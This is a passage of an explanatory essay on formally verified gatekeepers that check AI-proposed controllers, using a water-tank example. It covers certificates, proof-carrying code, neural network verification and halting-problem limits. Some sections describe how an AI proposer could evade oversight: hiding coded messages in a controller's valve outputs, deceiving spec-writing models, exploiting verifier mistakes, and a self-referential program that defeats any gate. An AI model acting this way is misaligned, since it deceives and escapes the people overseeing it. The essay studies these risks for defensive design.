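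Ammann also relies on monitoring. If the data stop matching the model, the system switches to a more cautious controller. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but finds them an odd addition to a guarantee, since nobody who believed the guarantee would need one. The two are compatible because the guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, which the monitor checks, though the word "guaranteed" can suggest that it holds unconditionally.

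A monitor can detect only some faults. In the tank, the reading should change at each step by between u − 4 and u − 2. If the main bursts and 6 units drain away while the valve adds 4, the reading drops by 2 when the model predicts no drop, and the monitor raises the alarm. By then the water has gone, and since the valve can't add more than 5, the backup can only slow the loss until someone repairs the pipe. The monitor would never detect the faulty sensor, because a reading that is always 3 units too high still changes by the amounts the model predicts. The engineers would need a second, independent gauge to catch it.

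Over long periods, a monitor also can't replace a good model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps should give us confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a minute and an ε of one in 10,000, this lower bound falls to about 36% after a week. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

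They also argue that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model merely makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair answer to Hatfield-Dodds, since an inspector who sees "the sensor is accurate" written down can test the sensor. They are less convincing when they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible, because such an AI might have an excellent model in a form that no person could audit.

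The last reply is to begin with digital systems, and the critics mostly agree. A program interacts mostly with other programs and a processor whose designers have defined its behaviour, so the world model is much easier to write. Dickson recommends verifying the code that runs power plants and water treatment works. Hatfield-Dodds would also welcome better software security, but doubts that it counts as an AI safety agenda. Hardware remains a weak point. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the machines they run on.

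### The programme changes course

In the revised plan that Ammann published in May 2026, ARIA redirected the £18 million meant for its machine-learning team to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs.

The revision also lowers expectations of international agreement. Dalrymple had wanted to persuade the world that, for a while, the most advanced AI could be used safely only behind gatekeepers. Rival countries might find it rational to agree if that period lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems still delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely and concentrates on making society more resilient. Anyone who builds a gatekeeper today should therefore expect other powerful systems to operate without one.

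The first applications are in cybersecurity, where results come faster than in physical engineering. Dalrymple's leading idea in ARIA's 2025 interview was a formally verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems or radar sites. These connections once ran over dedicated wires and now cross the internet. Ammann still lists physical systems as later applications.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but thought that major help with models and specifications would come only from a superintelligent system, if at all. AI now helps with proofs. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that two AI models working together produced annotations that verified 98.2% of 110 moderately complex programs, in two attempts on average. There is much less evidence that AI can build trustworthy models of physical systems.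 People should therefore use the time they save on proofs to work on the specifications and assumptions, where Ammann expects trust to concentrate.

### Auditing a specification

Letting AI write the specifications as well is dangerous if a faulty program can satisfy them. Some of AI's other errors do little harm because software catches them. Of the errors in preconditions, postconditions and related definitions that *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) analysed, 44% were violations that the compiler rejects at once, such as syntax or type errors.

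Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested for this with C programs from coding contests. For each program, they gave three AI models the code and the plain-English requirement it was supposed to meet, and asked for a formal specification. They did not reveal that 903 of the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make a wrong program fail verification. Each model wrote a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful for only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

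Most of the others failed verification too, but for bad reasons, such as a specification that misstated the requirement. In a gatekeeper, those failures would cause needless refusals. Wrong approvals were rarer. With GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three, 33 of the 903 wrong programs passed, or nearly 4%. In 27 of these cases, the AI had copied the program's mistake into the specification. This is like the engineers asking for a minimum of 10 and the AI specifying 8 because the controller's code contained an 8 by mistake. In the other six, the specification was too weak to expose the error, like a rule that only requires the inflow to be between 0 and 5.

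These rates probably understate what AI can now do, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, and some of the specifications they could not classify may have been right. But the contestants who wrote the programs were not trying to deceive anyone. A proposer that searched for programs likely to mislead the specification writer would presumably succeed more than 4% of the time.

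The obvious remedies did not help much. When the models first worked out the expected behaviour from the English text alone, the number of faithful specifications rose only from 676 to 680 out of 2,709. Repeated repair helped the two weaker models, but GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that repair can pull a specification towards the faulty program. A failed proof should therefore never be a reason to loosen the specification without a person's approval, and the proposer should have no say in the matter at all. (Who may amend a specification is a question about the gatekeeper's remit.)

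An audit can begin by checking whether the specification rules anything out. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 specifications that had passed a verifier, some from older tools and some from AI, and found that 25.7% ruled nothing out. A rule about what the controller must do "when the level is above 200" would have this flaw, because the level never exceeds 200 in the tank's world model, so every controller complies. *VerusEval* (2026) first checks for empty specifications, then tries to prove that the specification is neither weaker nor stronger than a trusted reference, and finally tests it on examples with known answers. A new system may have no trusted reference, in which case the specification can only be compared with the examples.

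Testing a specification on examples works surprisingly well. In the study of 110 programs, tests exposed weak specifications even when the program had passed verification, and adding examples that were supposed to fail helped in a few cases. *AfterVibe* (2026) reports that Agarwal and colleagues found that running specifications on examples catches errors that an AI judge misses. For the tank, an auditor would check that the specification rejects levels of 9 and 101 and accepts 10 and 100. The test at 9 would expose the mistaken minimum of 8.

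Such tests can't find what is missing from the world model, because people can't write a test for an event they haven't thought of, such as a burst main. Ammann is funding tools that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions. An untrusted AI can help with this search, because people can check each problem it raises. The rest of the audit takes place away from the computer. Someone has to check the town's records to see whether demand has ever exceeded 4, and lower a measuring stick into the tank to see whether the sensor is right.

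## Choosing the evidence a successor must bring

After people audit the tank's specification and world model, they must decide what evidence would show that the learned controller meets the specification. The developer might offer test results, an account of how the network works, or a mathematical proof. A small gatekeeper must be able to check the evidence without analyzing how the controller works or how the evidence was found.

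### Answers that come with a certificate

Ordinary algorithms provide the simplest examples. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21. A user who receives only the number 21 has to trust the program or repeat the work. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, argue that programs should return a certificate with every answer. Here the certificate is an equation:

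7 × 462 − 3 × 1071 = 21

The checker divides 1071 and 462 by 21, finds no remainder either time, and confirms the sum. The divisions show that 21 is a common divisor. The equation shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 462 and 1071 also divides the left-hand side and therefore 21.

A program that wrongly reported 7 would pass the two divisions but could not complete the certificate. Adding and subtracting multiples of 462 and 1071 always gives a multiple of 21, so no multipliers give 7. This holds however capable the program is, so the checker does not need to know what produced the answer.

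People who rely on the checker must understand the short argument about divisors. They don't need to know how the program found the multipliers 7 and −3, or even that suitable multipliers always exist. McConnell and colleagues illustrate this with a harder problem, deciding whether a network of points and lines can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. In 1991, the software library LEDA gained a program for this, based on an algorithm that mathematicians had proved correct. Two years later, a researcher sent the developers a crossing-free drawing of a network that the program had declared impossible to draw that way. The mistake was in the code rather than the algorithm, and the developers needed days to find it.

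They then made the program justify both answers. If it answers yes, it supplies a layout. If it answers no, it points to one of two small patterns in the network that can't be drawn without a crossing. Kuratowski's theorem guarantees that every network that can't be drawn without crossings contains such a pattern, but a user who sees the pattern doesn't need the theorem to check the answer.

McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms, although many problems still lack one. Each certificate covers a single answer, so the one for 1071 and 462 doesn't show that the answer for the next pair of numbers is correct. Checking the tank's inflows one at a time has the same limitation. To approve the controller itself, the gate needs evidence about every inflow the controller could choose.

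### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (George Necula, 1997) showed how a supplier can provide such evidence for a whole program. Suppose a stranger offers the tank's operator a tiny control program that uses the fallback's rule of adding 4 when the level is below 50 and 2 otherwise. Necula's method has five steps.

1. The operator publishes a safety policy. At every level x from 10 to 100, the program must choose an inflow u such that x + u − 4 ≥ 10 and x + u − 2 ≤ 100.

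2. A mechanical procedure works through the program's instructions and produces a formula, the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. For this program, the formula states that for every x from 10 to 100:

   if x < 50, then x + 4 − 4 ≥ 10 and x + 4 − 2 ≤ 100

   if x ≥ 50, then x + 2 − 4 ≥ 10 and x + 2 − 2 ≤ 100

3. The supplier proves the formula and attaches the proof to the program.

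4. The operator's computer works out the formula again from the program it received, and checks that the attached proof is a valid proof of exactly that formula.

5. The program runs as often as the operator likes, with no further checks.

The operator's computer repeats the second step because a dishonest supplier could otherwise attach a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 2 + 2 = 4. Repeating it also protects against tampering, so the proof can establish safety without cryptography. If somebody changes the 50 in the program to 5, the program will add only 2 at level 10, and the level could fall to 8. The formula is then false and has no valid proof. If somebody changes the 50 to 60, the program is still safe, so it does no harm if the old proof still fits.

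The first trials used packet filters, small programs that run inside an operating system and select which network messages an application receives. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) report that each filter's proof was checked once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed. The proof checker was about five pages of C code (section "Validating the Safety Proofs"). A filter and its proof together occupied roughly 400 to 1,200 bytes, and the proof was about three times as long as the code. Necula found the filters ten times faster than equivalent ones written for a standard system that checked every memory access as it happened.

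The supplier has to find the proof, which is the part that takes the most work. Proofs are hardest to find for programs with loops, because they need an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. Necula considers finding strong enough invariants the main obstacle to certifying programs in general.

### An inductive certificate for the tank

The tank's controller runs in an endless loop, so its certificate needs an invariant too. The obvious one is that the level lies between 10 and 100. If the level starts in that range and no step can take it out of it, it stays there forever.

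Suppose the developer promises that the learned controller adds at least 4 at levels up to 20 and at most 2 at levels from 90. Between those levels it may do anything the valve allows. Since demand removes between 2 and 4, there are three ranges to check:

| Current level | Inflow | Lowest next level | Highest next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 4 to 5 | 10 + 4 − 4 = 10 | 20 + 5 − 2 = 23 |
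| Between 20 and 90 | 0 to 5 | Above 20 + 0 − 4 = 16 | Below 90 + 5 − 2 = 93 |
| 90 to 100 | 0 to 2 | 90 + 0 − 4 = 86 | 100 + 2 − 2 = 100 |

The next level always lies between 10 and 100. These few calculations cover every controller that satisfies the promised condition, for any length of time and any sequence of demands within the limits.

The promise is stricter than it has to be, which leaves room for sensor error. At level 20, the controller could safely add nothing, because at least 16 units would remain. The weakest sufficient condition restricts the controller only below 14 and above 97. But if the controller follows the stricter promise for every sensor reading, including readings outside the permitted range, the true level stays between 10 and 100 even when the sensor is wrong by up to 6 units. A reading above 20 then means a true level above 14, which one step can't reduce below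 10. A gate that applied the weakest condition to the same readings would let the level fall to 7 if the sensor read only 3 units too high.

Engineers use the same idea for systems with many interacting quantities, where nobody can easily write down a safe range. They look for a function called a barrier certificate. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) explains that this function separates the starting states from the unsafe ones and proves by induction that the system never reaches an unsafe state. For the tank, the function could be the larger of 10 − x and x − 100, which is positive exactly when the level is out of range. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) states the theorem for systems that a neural network controls. Such a system is safe at every future time if the function is positive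 at every unsafe state and at no starting state, and no step leads from a state where the function is not positive to one where it is.

Ammann hopes that AI will find such functions where writing one by hand is hopeless. The function may itself be a neural network, found by alternately training a candidate and searching for states where it fails. The gate should not accept the end of that search as proof. Someone still has to show that the conditions hold at every state, which may be much harder than adding up three rows of a table.

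### Showing that an opaque controller keeps its promise

The table proves that any controller that keeps the promise is safe, but not that the learned controller keeps it. The gate could check each proposed inflow against the promise and use the fallback whenever the inflow would break it, but then the gate has to stay in place for as long as the controller runs.

The alternative is to prove something about the network in advance. If its only input were the level in whole units, the gate could run it at the 22 levels from 10 to 20 and from 90 to 100 and check the results. A useful controller would probably also take in the time, the weather forecast and the price of electricity. Ten inputs with 100 values each allow 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a million per second would need about three million years to finish. Testing a sample would almost certainly miss a controller whose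 only fault is that it adds nothing when the level is 13 and the time is 03:17, whether the fault was accidental or trained in deliberately. A valid proof covers every combination, including that one.

Such proofs are possible because a neural network is a long series of multiplications, additions and simple switches. A program called a network verifier can carry out these steps on ranges instead of single numbers. If the verifier enters levels from 10 to 20 and every possible value of the other inputs, and the output lies between 4.1 and 4.8, the first half of the promise holds.

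The method can fail to prove a promise that is true. Suppose the output is 4 plus one internal quantity minus another, and the two quantities are always equal, so the output is always 4. If the verifier uses only the fact that each quantity lies between 0 and 5, it computes an output range of −1 to 9. An imprecise range like this can cause a needless refusal, but it never causes a wrong approval. Better verifiers divide the inputs into smaller ranges or track how quantities depend on each other, which takes more computation.

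A proof about the network can be combined with the table about the tank. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a neural network that controls drug doses, describes an earlier method called VerSAILLE that takes this approach. Engineers first prove that a set of permitted actions keeps the system safe indefinitely, and the guarantee then applies to any network that stays within that set. Researchers demonstrated the method on aircraft collision avoidance. Tools that track the network and its surroundings together step by step can cover only a limited period, because their approximation errors accumulate.

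The verifier is another large program that somebody would have to trust. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a mature verifier correct would be close to infeasible. The remedy is to treat it as another untrusted proposer and have it write out a proof for a simpler program to check. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes how this approach developed for a verifier called Marabou. Its first proof checker used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so it could in principle mistake an inflow slightly below 4 for 4. Researchers then built a checker that avoids rounding errors and has itself been proved correct.

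Large networks remain difficult for verifiers that produce proofs. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out that other verifiers handle realistic networks by simplifying them, which proof-producing verifiers could not do. They propose two proofs, one that the simplified network has the required property and one that the simplification is faithful to the original. They describe their work as preliminary.

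Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly avoid the problem. They expect the inner workings of language models to be too messy to verify easily, so they want AI to turn what a network has learned into ordinary code and prove properties of that code. For the tank this looks like the better choice, if a page of code can save nearly as much water as the network. It is less clear that anyone could rewrite a system with much broader abilities this way.

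### Questioning a stronger prover

So far the proposer has sent its evidence in a single message. A gate can sometimes check more if it may ask questions.

Suppose a chemist tells the tank's engineer that two bottles contain water from different wells, but the engineer can't see or taste any difference. The engineer secretly tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass from it, and asks the chemist which bottle it came from. If the bottles hold the same water, the chemist can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the engineer has good reason to believe that the waters differ, even without knowing how the chemist tells them apart.

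Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) defines it as one in which the verifier must work in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The prover has unlimited time and memory. If the statement is true, an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier. If it is false, no prover has more than a tiny chance of doing so.

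Interactive proofs let a limited verifier check a surprising range of claims. *State of the Art Report* (2023) cites Shamir's 1992 theorem, which shows that such proofs exist for every problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One such problem is whether a player can force a win in a game with a limited number of moves. A written strategy might have to cover more sequences of moves than anyone could store, but a prover could convince the verifier in a conversation of manageable length.

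A gatekeeper that used such proofs would have to stop the proposer from predicting its random choices, just as 20 correct answers would prove nothing if the chemist could see the coin. Many practical schemes are "arguments", which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. A gate should prefer proofs that are sound against any prover, because the proposer may be far more capable than the people who estimated its limits, and AI models have recently found weaknesses in established cryptography.

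Developers can also train a model to provide the proofs. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes the "self-proving models" of Amit and colleagues, which prove to a fixed, hand-written verifier that each output is correct. Training can make the model succeed on most questions of the kind it practised on, while the verifier's soundness covers every question and every model, including one whose training went wrong. If asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, a poorly trained model might answer 7, but it could not convince the verifier, so the user would be left without an answer rather than misled.

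*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes methods that limit wrong approvals for every strategy a prover might use from those that limit only the average error over some set of tasks. A gatekeeper needs a limit that holds for every strategy, because the proposer chooses what to submit. A judge that is wrong once in 10,000 typical cases may be wrong in every case that a capable proposer searches out.

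The main objection to using a second AI as the verifier, where nobody can write one by hand, is that asking it repeatedly helps less than one might expect. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, proves that if each check errs with probability at most one third, the majority verdict of N independent checks errs with probability at most e^(−N/18). With 249 checks, the probability of error is at most about one in a million. But the checks must be independent, and an AI judge that misreads a proposal once may misread it the same way every time. Lu concludes that a learned judge needs a justification other than repeated agreement.

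### What people have to understand

Tegmark and Omohundro use the difference between finding a proof and checking it to answer the objection that nobody could follow a safety proof about something as complicated as a large language model. They argue that people need to understand only the specification and the proof verifier, not the proof itself. AI may write the program and the proof, but not the verifier.

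Two results in theoretical computer science provided evidence for this in October 2026. An OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on that assumption or a stronger version of it. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) reports that the refutation came with a proof that had been checked in Lean, a proof assistant in which every proof has to pass a small kernel. OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of approximate solutions to optimisation problems, with a version for Lean. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely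 new construction.

Lean's kernel did not have to be made more sophisticated to check these proofs. It used the same kind of rules that it applies to a textbook exercise, and it certified results that specialists had not found. (Kernels can contain errors, but people can look for them without understanding a new construction.) The example is imperfect. Fortnow notes that researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days, so the result was not beyond human understanding, although its validity didn't depend on anyone understanding it. More importantly, researchers had long agreed on what the hypothesis and the conjecture meant, and nobody has comparable experience with the statement that a particular AI system is safe.

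A more capable proposer doesn't change what a sound checker will accept. Lu tested this with an agent that repairs small logic programs. Using the checker's counterexamples to guide the search cut the average number of attempts from 1,094 to about 10, but the agent could reach the same 2,187 targets with or without them. The number of reachable targets rose, from 81 to 2,187, only when Lu changed the rules on which parts of a program the agent could edit. Greater ability helps a proposer find certificates that exist, but it can't create a valid one for a false claim.

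Tegmark and Omohundro are therefore right about the proof, but the part that people must understand may be larger than their answer suggests. Necula's five pages of code covered only the proof checker. Appel (2001) notes in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* that in one later system, the program that computes the verification condition took 23,000 lines of C, and that a bug there would make the computer check a proof of the wrong formula.

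In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel, Michael and colleagues removed that program by describing the processor's instructions directly in logic. This reduced the code that users had to trust to under 2,700 lines, compared with 36,000 in an earlier system. The specification accounted for 1,865 of those lines, including 105 that defined safety and 1,005 that described what each processor instruction does. People have to read every definition that appears in the theorem, because a wrong one changes what the proof establishes, but they can ignore definitions that appear only inside the proof. The supplier must also be unable to add axioms, because a single false one could make everything provable.

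For the tank, this means reading one equation, a few limits and the permitted range. The proof that the network satisfies its guarantee could be a million steps long without adding to what must be read.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the stated property, so it can miss harm that the controller itself causes. The promise in the tank's certificate allows any inflow at levels between 20 and 90, so the controller could satisfy it while switching the valve between 0 and 5 at every step. Such sudden changes of flow cause pressure surges, which can burst the main and push demand past the world model's limit. The engineers can add a limit on how fast the valve moves, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

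Some properties are hard to check even after people have thought of them, because they depend on how an output was produced. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. An overseer may be unable to judge what a system has produced without knowing how the system produced it, even if the overseer is more capable than the system. For example, an excellent novelist could read a program's story and not notice that the program had plagiarized it from an obscure magazine, even though copying it took no skill.

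The learned controller could similarly use the pattern of inflows to send messages to another machine that can read the tank's flow meter. Even if the valve accepts only whole numbers from 0 to 5 and moves once a minute, the pattern could carry up to about 3,700 bits a day. An inspector who sees only the inflows can't easily distinguish a coded message from a sensible response to demand. The certificate remains valid because the tank's level stays in range whether or not the inflows carry a message.

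One reply is to refuse any proposal that comes without conclusive evidence. This works for the water level and for greatest common divisors, where the certificate makes it irrelevant how the answer was produced. It works less well for plagiarism, because no short piece of evidence shows that a story resembles nothing ever written. The gate could compare the story with a fixed library, but that would enforce a weaker rule than originality.

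The overseer could instead look inside the system, or require it to explain how it reached its output. This addresses the problem most directly but suits a small gatekeeper badly. To check that the explanation matches what the system computed, the gatekeeper would have to follow the reasoning of a stronger system, which certificates were supposed to make unnecessary.

A third option is to remove the freedom that makes the history matter. At levels between 20 and 90, where every inflow is safe, the gate could randomly raise or lower the controller's proposed inflow by a small amount, keeping the result between 0 and 5. The certificate would still hold, and the noise would obscure much of any hidden message, though it would also reduce efficiency somewhat. This is probably the best of the three options for a valve. It would be much less useful for a system that writes advice for people, because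 random changes would spoil the advice, and whether the advice is honest depends on what the system knew when it wrote it.

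## Designing around what no gatekeeper can decide

Whatever rules of proof the gatekeeper accepts, some safe programs have no certificate under them. This limit comes from the mathematics of computation, so a more capable proposer cannot remove it.

### A program that does the opposite

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is called the halting problem. Henry Rice showed in 1953 that the difficulty extends to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs share or all programs lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. Take any program q that has the property, and suppose that a program that does nothing lacks it. Now write a program that first runs some puzzle in silence and then,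 if the puzzle ever stops, behaves exactly like q. This program has the property only if the puzzle stops, so anyone who could always detect the property could also solve the halting problem. (If doing nothing has the property, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.)

"Keeps the tank between 10 and 100" is a property of this kind, and the tank also allows a more direct proof. Suppose the gate always answers and is always right. Someone then submits a controller, D, that works as follows:

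1. D obtains a copy of its own code. A standard theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that programs can do this.
2. D runs the gate's program on that copy and waits for the answer.
3. If the answer is "approve", D adds no water from then on, and the tank runs dry.
4. If the answer is "refuse", D adds exactly what the fallback would add.

If the gate approves D, D empties the tank, and if it refuses D, it has rejected a controller that would have kept the level in range. Since the gate always answers, it must make one of these mistakes, so no such gate can exist. The proof doesn't depend on how the gate works, so it applies to an AI reviewer as much as to a short checklist.

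### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser and colleagues apply this argument to AI systems that propose changes to themselves. The gate should approve exactly those updates that make the system better. But a gate that always reaches a verdict will misjudge an update that performs well if refused and badly if approved, so it cannot be both sound and complete. They note that the mathematics is classical, but they also examine several ways one might hope to avoid this result.

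One way to ask less of the gate is to have it search a list of proposals and return a single improvement whenever the list contains one, instead of judging every update. No gate can always do this, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Suppose the first proposal performs badly if the gate picks it and well otherwise, and all the others are copies of the present system. If the gate picks the first proposal, it has picked a bad one. If it does not, the first proposal is an improvement, and the gate has failed to return it.

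Random choices do not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins and is wrong about any update at most a third of the time. A second program could work through every possible sequence of tosses, calculate how often the gate accepts the update, and give the more common answer. That program would always be right without tossing any coins, which the first result rules out.

Hiding the gate's code makes D harder to write, because the proposer no longer knows what to run in step 2. But the bad program still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict them. Moser and colleagues therefore think secrecy defends against a particular attacker but doesn't restore the guarantee. As they also point out, their theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a computer program. But that gives no reason to think people would do better on the hard cases.

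### What finite evidence can establish

A gate can at least confirm any violation from a record of the program's steps. Pérez-Acle considers programs that must never perform a forbidden operation, such as opening the tank's drain. If a program opens the drain at step 900, a record of those 900 steps proves the violation. A record of 900 harmless steps doesn't prove that the program is safe, because it may open the drain at step 901.

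Pérez-Acle gives an example of a program that nobody can clear, though it is only a few lines long. It checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is therefore safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any test that anyone has time to run. To certify it, someone would have to prove the conjecture.

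Pérez-Acle also works out which requirements on a program's visible behaviour finite evidence can confirm. They are those for which every compliant program, at some point, produces a finite record that settles the matter, so that nothing it does later can change the verdict. (A computer must also be able to list the records that count.) The difference shows up when one compares requirements for the tank's controller:

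| Requirement | Can finite evidence expose every violator? | Can finite evidence clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| It never opens the drain | Yes | No |
| The log it publishes is the same whichever of two secrets it holds | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |
| It writes an audit entry in a given test run | No | Yes |
| It does not open the drain within its first T steps | Yes | Yes, at a cost of about T steps |

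The secret is harder to protect than the drain because some leaks never show up in a finite record. A difference at entry 40 between the two logs proves a leak. But if one log stops at entry 40 while the other continues, the shorter one may just be slow. Similarly, a request that has gone unanswered for a year may still be answered tomorrow.

### The price of a time limit

The last row of the table suggests that the gate should set a time limit of T steps and check only what a program does within that limit. The gate can always determine this by running the program for T steps in a sandbox, where the program has no access to the real valve or drain.

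Pérez-Acle proves that there is no general shortcut. Suppose D has a deadline, step T, by which it must run the gate on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gate predicts. If the gate answers quickly, D has time to make that answer wrong. A gate that is right about every program must therefore take on the order of T steps on some of them. Some of these programs are very short, because D needs only a few extra characters to state a much longer deadline. A check that is always faster than the sandbox must sometimes abstain or make a mistake.

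Real computers have limited memory, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle, but the number of steps required is impractical even for very small memories. A program with m bits of memory, running without further input, can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it has done nothing wrong after 2ᵐ steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. With only 300 bits, less than a short text message, 2ᵐ is already about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

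Pérez-Acle shows that a gate that is always right about programs with m bits of memory must itself use more than m bits minus an allowance that depends on the length of the gate's code. If it used less, D could run the gate within D's own m bits and contradict it. For an advanced AI system, the gatekeeper would need about as much memory as the AI, which seems to rule out a small gatekeeper.

### Why a small gate is still possible

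The theorem applies to a gate that must give the correct answer about every program, which a small gate does not have to do. It can refuse any program it cannot judge, and it can leave the hard work to the proposer by requiring a certificate. Refusing D is a mistake, because D becomes a safe controller when the gate refuses it. But D never runs the tank, and the operator loses only a program that nobody wanted.

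Some losses of this kind are unavoidable. For any sound gate that approves programs based on certificates, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program, about as long as the gate's own code, that the gate will never approve. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the drain if it finds one. A sound gate accepts no such certificate, so the search never ends and the drain stays shut. The engineers could add this program to the gate by hand, but there would then be another safe program that the enlarged gate never approves.

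What the operator needs is a gate that approves the programs people depend on and no dangerous ones. Pérez-Acle expresses this with three sets. Let O contain the programs that the gate is obliged to admit, P all the permitted programs, and A those that the gate actually admits. The gate does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so that A includes everything in O and nothing outside P. A gate that always answers can achieve this exactly when a computer can decide which programs belong to some suitable A. If the gate may leave some proposals waiting forever, it needs only to be able to confirm, eventually, each program that does belong.

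For the tank, A could be limited to tables that list one inflow for each whole-number level from 10 to 100. The gate checks the 91 entries with the inequalities it already uses and admits the table if they all pass. It rejects every controller that is not a table, including many safe ones. If the level is the learned controller's only input, its developer can still get it approved by writing out its choices as a table.

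A crude rule can reject a larger share of permitted programs as programs grow. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "the forbidden operation appears nowhere" on every machine of a certain simple type. It never admitted a forbidden machine, but it admitted 71.9% of the permitted machines with three internal states and only 47.3% of those with five. If the operator insists that the gate admit every safe program, O is the same as P, and A cannot be simpler than P.

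### eBPF, a gate that refuses many safe programs

Linux has a gatekeeper of this type. A system called eBPF lets people add programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as handling network traffic. Since a mistake there can crash the machine, a component called the verifier must first prove each program safe. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes how it starts at the first instruction, follows every possible path and tracks what each processor register could contain.

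Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example of a safe program that the verifier refuses. The program stores two records, one after the other, in 800 bytes of memory. If the first record takes up n bytes, the program allows the second at most 800 − n, so the second ends no later than byte

n + (800 − n) = 800

The verifier computes that n and 800 − n each lie between 0 and 800. But it doesn't track that they always add up to 800, so it adds the two maximums, calculates that the program might write as far as byte 1,600, and rejects the program.

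Such refusals create a lot of work for programmers. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined 72 changes that developers had made to satisfy the verifier, and found that the original program had been safe every time. They had searched for such cases, so the figure does not show how often the verifier is wrong. In 27 cases the developers had to break up or simplify a program because it exceeded the verifier's limits on size or complexity, which have no bearing on whether a program is safe. The makers of a data cache called BMC had to split what should have been two programs into seven. According to the Linux kernel's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier explores at most a million instructions, and the only way to find out whether it will accept a program is to try.

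The reasons for a refusal can also be obscure. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct program that does little more than add one to a number. If the program is compiled without optimisations, the verifier rejects it for an invalid memory access. The error message identifies the instruction where verification stopped, but the problem began earlier.

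A more sophisticated verifier would refuse fewer safe programs, but it would also put more code into the kernel that everyone has to trust. Certificates avoid this trade-off, and two projects that preceded *Keel* used them in a limited form of proof-carrying code. When the verifier cannot establish that a step is safe, it writes a formula stating that the program reaches the step and breaks the rule there. An untrusted solver outside the kernel looks for a proof that the formula contradicts itself, and a checker inside the kernel tests the proof. For the program with two records, the proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. These projects showed that the kernel could accept thousands of safe programs that it had previously refused. Cai and colleagues also prove that their checker's running time grows only in proportion to the size of its input, so a hostile supplier can't tie up the kernel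 with a certificate that takes extremely long to check.

eBPF is weaker evidence about hostile proposers. Jia and colleagues explain that its safety rules now aim to prevent programming errors and not deliberate attacks, and that trusted administrators install the programs. An AI system that wanted to get past the gate would search for the verifier's mistakes, which an ordinary programmer has no reason to do.

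### Limiting the run instead of predicting it

Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly run programs submitted by strangers, handles the halting problem differently, by requiring each transaction to state the maximum number of steps it may take. *Computation And Turing-Completeness*, a section of the project's white paper, explains that a malicious user could otherwise stall the network with an endless loop, and that nobody can recognise all such loops in advance. If a transaction exceeds its limit, the network reverses its effects and keeps the fee. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) also caps any single transaction at 16,777,216 units of "gas", Ethereum's measure of computation.

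This works because the network can reverse an entry in its records. The tank's gate could likewise give the controller one second to propose an inflow and use the fallback if nothing arrives, since a late proposal has not moved any water. But it could not let the controller run the valve for an hour and then undo that hour's flow.

### How often a short test fails

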